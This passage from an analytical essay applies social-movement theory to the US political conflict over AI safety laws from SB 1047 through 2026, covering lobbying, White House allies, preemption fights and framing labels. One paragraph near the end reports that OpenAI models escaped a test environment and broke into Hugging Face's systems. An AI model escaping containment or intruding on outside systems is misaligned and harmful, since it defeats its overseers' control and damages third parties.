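Newsom's reasons only partly matched those of the bill's opponents. He mentioned innovation, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that a California-only law might be justified. His complaint about small models also points toward a law that covers more companies, including the startups that had campaigned against this one. A supporter of the bill replied in the newsletter thezvi that rules about use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on every user of a dangerous system.

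Brice describes the lobbying against the bill as intense, but Newsom's veto message can't show how much it influenced him. Wiener responded that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Legal Dive). Newsom then convened a group of experts, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53.

### Material, anticipated or ideological?

Large technology companies opposed SB 1047 openly, and OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules instead. But many of the loudest opponents were founders and investors whom the bill would not have regulated. Research on threat as a motive for protest helps explain this. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida 2019) distinguishes a grievance, a problem people already have, from a threat, the prospect that things will get worse unless they act. Charles Tilly argued in 1978 that a given amount of threat produces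 more collective action than the same amount of opportunity, the prospect of gaining something new. Later researchers connected this with evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

SB 1047 offered startups some gains, including a plan for public computing and, until legislators dropped it, the rule on fair prices. The founders who campaigned were responding to possible losses, as Tilly would predict. A simpler explanation is that the gains were doubtful, since the computing plan depended on money the legislature had not yet provided.

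A bill can be threatening enough to mobilize people even if it never becomes law. Almeida describes how immigrants and their supporters marched in hundreds of American cities in 2006 against a bill in Congress that would have further criminalized undocumented immigrants. The locations of the marches closely matched those where activists had organized three years earlier, which suggests that people need an existing organization to act on a threat. Most of his cases involve people with little power, but a venture capital firm with $35 billion has staff, lawyers and an audience, so it can respond to a much smaller threat.

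In the earlier inequality, $L$ was what a group would lose if the movement won. For a company below the thresholds it has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + q\,L_{\text{later}}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss from the bill itself, $L_{\text{later}}$ is the loss from stricter laws that might follow, and $q$ is the chance that this bill would lead to them. For most startups $L_{\text{text}}$ was small and indirect, so their reason to fight depended on $q$, which nobody could measure. Almeida stresses that people have to perceive a threat before they act on it, and that organizers help by explaining the harm and who is to blame. Andreessen Horowitz did this for startups, while Wiener accused the firm of fearmongering. The campaign may therefore have caused some of the founders' alarm as well as resulting from it.

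The amendments offer a rough way to tell the motives apart. A company worried about direct costs should soften its position as those costs fall, as Anthropic did. Andreessen Horowitz did not soften its position, which is consistent with either worry about precedent or opposition on principle to regulating the development of AI. It also had a material motive, because some of its companies might have crossed the threshold and the final bill still required audits and allowed heavy penalties.

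The premise that SB 1047 threatened its opponents' interests therefore holds, but more weakly than their account suggests. Meta and other large developers had reason to fear direct costs, and Andreessen Horowitz had investments that later laws could affect. For an ordinary startup, the threat was mostly a prediction about future legislation, made partly by investors with more at stake.

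## Allies in the White House: the Trump administration from 2025

Opponents of SB 1047 won without an ally in the White House. Joe Biden was still president when the governor, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill. Less than four months later, Donald Trump took office and gave AI policy posts to people from the investors' circle. These appointments seem to meet Meyer and Staggenborg's third condition for a countermovement, the availability of political allies, but whether they meet it depends on what an ally has to do.

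### What an ally does

An elite ally is a person or institution that uses established power to help a movement. Almeida (2010), writing about popular movements in Latin America, includes celebrities, lawyers, scientists, foundations and religious institutions. The third condition, as Simin Fadaee restates it in Derichs and Fennert's collection, is that allies have to be available "to facilitate the organization of oppositional mobilization". Officials can do this by bringing opponents together, hiring them, sharing information early or making their cause respectable enough for others to join. An official who shares their aims without helping anyone organize may change policy just as much but doesn't meet this condition.

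These two kinds of ally have opposite effects on the earlier inequality, $L(p_0 - p_1) > c$. An ally who helps opponents organize lowers $c$, the cost, or $p_1$, the chance that they lose despite the effort. An ally who would block the laws anyway lowers $p_0$, the chance that they lose if they do nothing, and so gives them less reason to act. Staggenborg describes a similar effect in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, where the impetus to mobilize passed to the losing side after the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling. So a president who just gave the opposition what it wanted might have weakened it as a movement.

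### What the administration did in 2025

On his first day in office, Trump repealed Biden's AI order, ending developers' duty to report safety tests. The repeal was part of an order that canceled 78 of Biden's executive actions. Biden had also signed an order six days earlier to speed up the building of data centers on federal land, and Trump left that one in force until July. On January 23 Trump told his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days, with the aim of American "dominance" in AI.

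Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at a summit in Paris on February 11. He told them that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised them to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, since the rules may mainly protect that company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, though about 60 countries did. The refusal is weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety than the speech, because the declaration contained little about catastrophic risk and also disappointed many safety advocates.

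The White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommendations, on July 23. Under the plan, agencies would look for rules to repeal, speed up permits for data centers and encourage open-weight models. They would also consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding, although the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan also included recommendations that could have come from an AI safety group, such as research into how models reach their outputs and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but objected to the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

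### The officials and where they went

Several of the people who shaped this policy came from venture capital. Trump chose David Sacks as his AI and crypto "czar" in December 2024. Sacks is a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, had just left Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers. Before he entered politics, Vance had run a venture fund whose backers included Marc Andreessen.

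Sacks gave up the post in March 2026. As a special government employee, he could work only 130 days in any 12 months, but the limit counts days worked, so he was able to hold the title for about 15 months. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside committee that covers more than AI, and promised to keep promoting the legislative framework that the White House had released the week before. The new role gave him less formal authority but still let him advise the president.

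Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. If the institution campaigns against safety laws, he will be a clear example of an official who helps the opposition organize. But he left ten months after Leading the Future launched, so his departure can't explain why that network exists.

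Chris Fall, head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also resigned in July after three months in the job. The center, formerly the safety institute, tests AI models for the government. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. Fall could have left over a policy dispute or for personal reasons.

### Who influenced whom

Donations and appointments are good evidence that AI safety's opponents gained access to the White House through money or persuasion. Sacks co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. The following month Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and both gave money to a super PAC that supported him. Andreessen later said that meetings with Biden's officials that spring had helped him decide, because he believed they wanted a few large companies to control AI under close government supervision.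 This is one participant's account of private meetings, and he had other grievances, including cryptocurrency and taxes. If his account is accurate, though, events happened in the order the theory predicts: investors felt threatened, looked for an ally and backed him, and then their associates took office.

Trump's position predates their support, however. He promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, more than seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. His first administration had instructed federal agencies to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI in November 2020, 18 months before effective accelerationism began.

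The largest donation fits poorly with the theory that donors bought access. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, and he had publicly supported SB 1047. If money had decided the administration's view of AI safety, Musk's should have counted for more than Andreessen's. Some of the other gifts came too late to have caused the policy. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, in the second half of 2025, after the White House had published the Action Plan. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Google and Meta were among the companies that helped pay for Trump's White House ballroom, and treats this as an effort to protect their business. Gifts like these may help maintain access that others had already gained.

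The administration gave growth and competition with China as its reasons, and hostility to Biden explains why it began with a mass repeal. Commercial influence explains its chip policy at least as well as rivalry with China does. Sacks presided over a loosening of Biden's limits on shipments of AI chips to China, as Nvidia had wanted. He argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, while Republican China hawks thought the sales would help a rival catch up. The chip decision is weak evidence about the administration's motives on safety laws, though, because the companies disagreed about those laws.

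Parties can also influence movements, and Inclusive Peace (2024) notes that they sometimes create allied ones to pursue goals they already had. Leading the Future, the opposition's largest fund, was pursuing the administration's policy on AI, but the White House did not create or control it. If it had, one would expect Trump's aides to welcome the network. Instead, NBC News reported in the fall of 2025 that they were annoyed by it, partly because a former aide to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, helped run it.

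Most likely, Trump arrived with a general dislike of AI regulation and people from venture capital supplied much of the detail. The support for open-weight models and the warning that big companies use safety rules against small ones were themes of Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech" campaign. But Vance had made the same point about big companies at a Senate hearing in July 2024, and he had known these investors for years. When officials and donors have worked together for that long, it may be impossible to say who persuaded whom.

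The premise that officials were willing to help before the opposition reached full size holds for Leading the Future, which launched seven months after Trump took office. It is weaker for the campaign against SB 1047, which had some Democratic sympathizers in Congress but no assurance from Newsom, and it fails for e/acc, which began without any officials' support. Even for Leading the Future, there is little evidence for the premise as Fadaee more strictly words it. Officials gave investors jobs and access, and a podcast that Sacks co-hosts helped put on the event where Trump presented the Action Plan, but this does not amount to building the opposition's organizations.

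### Republicans on the other side

The alliance never included the whole Republican Party. When the Senate voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, only one senator, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the dissent, because the provision was already doomed and even Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate version, voted to remove it. But the opposition that doomed it was real. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal because she feared it would still weaken laws that protect children and musicians.

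Josh Hawley of Missouri went further, introducing a bill in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing program before release. Few proposals from either party come closer to what AI safety advocates want. Outside government, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigned against blocking state AI laws, arguing that this would leave large technology companies answerable to nobody.

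State politicians also had institutional reasons. The 17 governors who wrote to Congress in June 2025, and later Ron DeSantis, were defending powers that they or their legislatures already used. The White House was willing to fight its own party over those powers. In early 2026 it told legislators in Republican Utah that it opposed HB 286, Doug Fiefia's failed bill. An administration can help AI safety's opponents block a bill for less money than a super PAC would spend, although Utah's senators might have rejected HB 286 even without the White House's letter.

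Abortion politics produced similar splits. Staggenborg mentions two Republican legislators in Arizona who voted with Democrats in 2024 to repeal an 1864 abortion ban, and three Republican women in South Carolina's senate who joined a filibuster against a new ban. Neither group had joined the abortion rights movement. Most Republicans who defend state AI laws are allies of AI safety only in the weak sense. They help it preserve these laws, but Blackburn's concern for musicians, for example, gives her no reason to build an organization to prevent human extinction.

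### The autumn of 2026

A movement that relies on a president also has to live with his changes of mind. Ingrid El Masry argues in Derichs and Fennert's collection that Tunisia's authoritarian state granted women equal rights from above, and that existing women's groups lost their independence. American accelerationists do not face that danger from the government, but they had put much of their hope for federal policy in one official.

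In mid-September 2026 Trump was still dismissing regulation. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29 he signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), Trump called it morally binding and praised self-regulation.

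AI safety advocates have long demanded audits like these, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and no law punishes a company for ignoring the findings. An investor who opposes safety laws could easily accept this, and might welcome it if it persuaded Congress that a statute was unnecessary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. If it did, the accord would become the kind of rule that opponents of safety laws had organized to prevent.

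On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The force planned to consult groups including AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a wider circle than venture capital, though consultation does not guarantee influence.

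Clayton, a lawyer, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The accord resembles the system the commission enforces for company accounts, in which a firm keeps internal controls, pays an outside auditor and has a board committee oversee both. The two differ in enforcement, because the commission can sue a company whose accounts are false. Clayton's appointment to his new post can't have inspired the accord, since the companies signed it five days before Trump appointed him.

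The force has two jobs that may conflict. iDNES.cz reports that it is supposed to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton must also prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. A related task force, which the Justice Department announced on November 5, mostly targets foreign states, criminal organizations and people who commit fraud. That focus fits an administration that worries more about who might steal or misuse American AI than about what American developers build.

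The accord does cover the developers' own systems. Officials and the signatories met on December 3 and set deadlines for it, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). (The statement names xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Anthropic attended the meeting, despite its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

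One explanation of this turn is that the accelerationists' allies, Sacks and Krishnan, had left their White House posts by July. The accord followed within three months. But a midterm election was also approaching and voters were angry about AI, so Trump might have wanted something to show them whoever was advising him. He had accepted some of the advocates' methods while rejecting their reasons. In December iDNES.cz reported that he still did not share the fear of AI escaping human control and believed nobody could slow its development.

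The technology companies may change their position before Trump changes his. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Those investigations could turn closeness to Trump, which was worth paying for in 2025, into a liability, although companies that want federal contracts will still need his goodwill until January 2029.

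## Moving the fight between states, Congress and the White House

Trump's support had limits because no president can repeal a state law, so much of the conflict has been about which government gets to decide. Venue shifting means moving a conflict from an institution where one side is losing to another where it expects to do better. The venue can be a state legislature, Congress, a court or the White House.

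A federal system encourages both sides to move the fight because each venue has its own voters, members and rules. An AI bill that could never get 60 votes in the US Senate needs only majorities in the legislature and a governor's signature in California or New York. A loss in one place is rarely final. If a governor vetoes a bill, another state can pass it, and if Congress refuses to block state laws, the president can still sue the states. A federal statute that clearly displaced state law would come closest to ending the fight, but the losers could try to repeal it.

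Halfmann (2023), in *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation*, studied the National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws (NARAL) in the years before the Supreme Court legalized abortion in 1973. He argues that when a group enters a new venue to pursue an opportunity, it lacks the specific resources it needs to win there and forms a coalition with another group to get them. A group that is good at lobbying legislators, for example, may have no trial lawyers. Staggenborg adds that working in coalitions let the abortion rights movement use a wider range of tactics.

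Halfmann's evidence comes from one organization, but we can check whether his mechanism holds for AI. If it does, either side should gain new partners when it changes venue, and those partners should have something the new venue requires.

### From the states to Congress

Senators held a series of forums on AI in 2023 and published a policy roadmap in 2024, but Congress passed no safety law. Advocacy groups that wanted binding rules took their proposals to the states, where they sponsored SB 1047. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told a panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. His account is true of the national groups, which could have lobbied either level of government, but a state legislator who writes a state bill hasn't shifted venue, because he already works at the state level.

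The opposition replied in Congress in May 2025, when Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The bill was a good choice because Senate rules let certain budget bills pass with a simple majority, which means the minority can't block them. Every provision in such a bill has to be mainly about taxes or spending, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, which a state could in principle refuse.

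The moratorium now needed only 50 senators and the vice president, but it lost 99 to 1 on July 1. Many of the people who helped defeat it had more influence over Republican senators than AI safety groups did. They included Republican governors, musicians, child safety campaigners and 40 state attorneys general from both parties. This partly fits Halfmann's mechanism, since these were the partners the advocates needed in Washington. But the governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and would probably have objected even if no AI safety group had asked them to.

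### SB 53, the defense bill and the executive order

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing. On July 9, eight days after the Senate rejected the moratorium, he expanded it into a safety bill. Wiener said he was following the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after his 2024 veto. The group's final report, published on June 17, recommended more transparency and incident reporting. These recommendations predated the Senate vote, but the vote removed an obstacle, since a moratorium would have made the bill much less useful.

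SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on the same subject, so its supporters were willing to use preemption when they controlled the higher level of government.

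In November 2025 House Republican leaders, with Trump's public encouragement, tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and members often vote for even if they dislike one provision. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, legislators in both parties objected to preemption, and negotiators omitted it from the text they published on December 7. A year later lawmakers were trying to use the next defense bill to limit chip sales to China, according to Lau and colleagues, so people who want stricter rules can use the same tactic.

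Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, four days after the negotiators published their text. Newspapers had obtained a draft in November, so his staff had prepared the order while the effort in Congress was still going on. This is the clearest case of venue shifting in the conflict, because the administration lost twice in Congress and then pursued the same aim through an order that needed no votes.

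Besides creating a litigation task force and threatening states' broadband money, Trump asked the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress, tacitly admitting that an order could not override state laws on its own. The bill was to leave state child safety laws alone. Child safety was the objection to the moratorium that Republicans had found hardest to dismiss, though musicians and governors had also helped defeat it.

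### New York's late changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order. New York governors often leave contested bills until the end of the year, and Hochul had spent weeks negotiating changes to this one, so the timing doesn't necessarily show defiance.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace much of the RAISE Act's text with the language of California's SB 53. Under her agreement with legislators, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. Legislators gave up a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to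 $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026, and the main duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Although companies had failed to stop the state laws, these changes gave them some of what they had sought from Congress. Two of the most important states for the industry now had similar rules, which weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and New York had dropped the provision that could have stopped a release.

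### Washington and the states in 2026

The White House also intervened in Utah's legislature with a February 12 letter opposing Fiefia's HB 286. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though one local race is weak evidence of how voters judged the bill. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

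On March 20 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had requested in December. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. The framework has no legal force, so it returned the question to Congress, the only institution that could settle it for the whole country.

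The trade group CCIA had already prepared an economic case for a national rule. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Assuming that state safety laws would barely slow adoption would produce a much smaller estimate.

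States kept legislating while they waited for Congress. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, but he signed it. Illinois enacted SB 315, a safety law for frontier developers that is broadly similar to California's and New York's.

California's 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside checks on AI. In the version of SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan drafted it that year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules that protect their independence. California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and both bills were already before it in 2025, so they can't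 have been responses to the December order or the March framework.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which centers on notices to consumers, on May 14. EPIC complained that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

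### The bargain in the House

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered each side something. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

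Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the preemption. They predicted that the industry would use it in court to get state laws struck down. Their fear was reasonable, because judges would have had to decide which laws target "development".

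The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, kept only the part of the draft about frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would bar states from placing new requirements on developers, but would not affect general laws that apply to all businesses, protections for minors, or rules for people who use or deploy AI. AI safety groups had the most to lose from this version, because states could still regulate chatbots that children use but could add few rules of their own about catastrophic risk.

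Some of the states' defenders might accept such a division. Fiefia said at the December panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That position is hard to reconcile with his own bill, which called for safety plans from frontier developers. He also attacked a three-year freeze, which he attributed to the FRONTIER Act, though the other accounts place it in the June draft.

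Trahan proposed her federal floor after Democrats won both chambers in November. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by December 1. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who each wrote a state AI law, also won House seats, according to NDTV Profit. By the end of 2026, safety advocates were turning to Congress, which had been the opposition's preferred venue in 2025.

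### Why blocking is easier than winning

Safety advocates need Congress to pass a safety law, while their opponents need it to preempt state laws. The Senate's 60-vote requirement lets 41 senators block a federal safety law. After the election Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded advocates that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Preemption normally needs 60 votes too, so a stalemate in Congress protects developers from a federal safety law but leaves state laws in force.

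To stop state laws, the opposition has to pass a federal law, win in court, or defeat the bills one at a time. Suppose that it can defeat a safety bill in any given state with probability $b$, that advocates try in $n$ states, and that the results are independent. The chance that no state passes one is

$$P(\text{no state law}) = b^{\,n}$$

If $b = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, this is about 0.35. An opposition that wins nine fights out of ten would probably see at least one law pass, and one may be enough if it is in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. State legislatures are not really independent, since they copy one another's bills and a defeat in one can discourage the next. Even so, the formula shows why a coalition with a good record in the states would still want a single national decision.

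Neither side will find it easy to pass a federal law in 2027. Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass a safety law, and Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. A Republican bill to bar state laws would need 16 Democratic senators and a majority in a Democratic House. Republicans won't be able to use the simple-majority route that Cruz tried in 2025, because it requires control of both chambers, which they will have lost.

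Preemption is hard to win in court too. Without a federal AI statute, a challenger has to argue that a state law conflicts with an older federal law or the Constitution. One such argument is that the law unduly burdens commerce between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California law on pork, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. AI developers could still win on other grounds, such as free speech, but they can't count on a judge to strike down a law just because it is expensive for companies based in other states.

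### Did each side react to the other?

When one side changes venue soon after the other, it may be responding to its opponent, or an election or a deadline may have prompted both moves. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (Meyer and Staggenborg, 2008) divides a movement's strategy into its arenas, tactics and demands, and follows both sides of the abortion conflict through New York Times reports from 1959 to 1996. Activists were influenced by their opponents, but both sides were also responding to the same political opportunities.

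| Move | Who chose the venue | Best explanation of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May 2025 | House Republicans | Reaction to state AI laws of all kinds; Senate rules explain the choice of bill |
| Expansion of SB 53, July 2025 | Wiener | Newsom's veto and his expert group's report |
| Attempt through the defense bill, November 2025 | House Republican leaders and Trump | Reaction to the July defeat; the yearly calendar supplied the bill |
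| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Trump | Reaction to two defeats in Congress |
| Signature of the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Hochul | New York's legislative calendar |
| Letter against Utah's HB 286, February 2026 | The White House | Direct reaction to a safety bill |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | The White House | Follow-up that Trump had ordered in December |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Illinois legislators | Federalism, after California and New York had acted |
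| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | California legislators | The two-year session |
| Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Trahan | The Democratic victory |

The idea of reaction fits the opposition's moves much better than the advocates'. House Republicans and the White House responded to laws that states had passed or were about to pass, then to their own defeats. The advocates' allies in the states mostly acted on their own schedules, and would probably have passed similar laws if nobody in Washington had tried to stop them. Trahan changed her position when she had the opportunity. She had accepted limits on the states while Republicans held the House, and withdrew those limits when Republicans lost it.

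Only the Utah letter, among the moves in the table, was clearly aimed at an AI safety bill. The moratorium and the executive order targeted state AI laws in general, and the only example Trump named was a discrimination law. AI safety's success in the states therefore explains part of the push for preemption, but the hundreds of bills on other subjects might have prompted the same push. Child safety seems to explain much of the resistance to preemption, since federal proposals have repeatedly exempted child safety laws.

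### Preemption and the courts in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not barred the states from regulating AI. The FRONTIER Act had not passed, and Trahan had not released the full text of her new version. Every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress meets in January, so she will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

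No court had ruled on the administration's own legal theories by the end of November. In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's new law removed the administration's first target.

Attorney General Todd Blanche merged Trump's task force for suing states into the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in October, and the new group took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Fighting state laws had been the old group's "sole responsibility". The new one also coordinates criminal cases and recommends enforcement priorities. It will still handle civil suits and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to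 the memorandum quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The new group could continue the campaign against state laws, but that campaign now competes with its other work.

Critics of the developers have also gone to court. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12 to stop the development of advanced systems that they say spread the means for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The plaintiffs fit Halfmann's mechanism well. The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, the Heat Initiative works on child safety, and Public Citizen has decades of experience in litigation. But a shared alarm about AI could also have brought them together, even if they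 didn't need each other's skills.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' escape from a test environment in July, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains that Bonta relied on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found.

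Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbots, including harm to children, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Laws on nuisance and unfair competition apply to every business, and even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left such laws in force, so preemption on those terms would probably not end Bonta's suit. But a ruling would bind only OpenAI, so advocates who want the same rules for every developer still need a legislature to pass them.

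## "Doomers", "accelerationists" and other labels

Most legislators, judges and voters can't check technical claims about AI themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Each side has therefore put a lot of effort into describing the other.

Sociologists call this kind of work framing. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) explain that activists use a frame to identify a problem and who is to blame for it, propose a solution, and give others a reason to act. Counterframing is an attempt to rebut, undermine or neutralize an opponent's frame.

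People in the AI dispute use language against their opponents in three ways that are easy to confuse. They label an opponent (a "doomer"), attack the opponent's motives (for example, by saying he is paid to hold his view), or take over the opponent's words, as Verdon and bayeslord did when they turned "effective altruism" into "effective accelerationism". A label can be fair even if the accompanying claim about motives is false.

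It is hard to tell how well these labels work. Benford and Snow complain that studies of framing contests rarely explain why one side wins, beyond the circular claim that the winner's frame resonated more. The popularity of a word like "doomer" shows that people enjoy using it, but it is weak evidence that the word has changed anyone's mind about a law.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

By 2008 "doomer" was in use on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon begin a permanent decline. The e/acc *Notes* of July 2022 addressed "AGI alarmists" instead. Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on a16z's website on June 6, 2023, that professional AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he told the technology writer Ben Thompson later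 that month that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. This is his own account, but it is better evidence than the dates alone that he was reacting to the advocates' success with officials.

Andreessen applied "doomer" to people who feared extinction, but also to people who worried about hate speech or unemployment. By this usage, even Gebru, one of the AI safety movement's harshest critics, could count as a doomer.

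An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some reasons to not say doomer*, objects that outsiders use the word more than the people it describes do, and that the word turns an estimate someone could revise into part of their identity. Its writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of disaster above about 80%, but heard other definitions after asking a few people at a party. The essay suggests "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead. Some advocates accept "doomer" anyway because it is short and people roughly understand it.

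The vagueness of "doomer" matters in policy arguments. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may want safety tests, while someone who puts it at 95% may want a worldwide ban. If both are called doomers, an opponent can use the proposed ban to discredit the tests. Andreessen's essay repeatedly mentions airstrikes on data centers. Yudkowsky had proposed these as a way to enforce an international ban, but the extinction statement that many AI researchers signed contains no such proposal.

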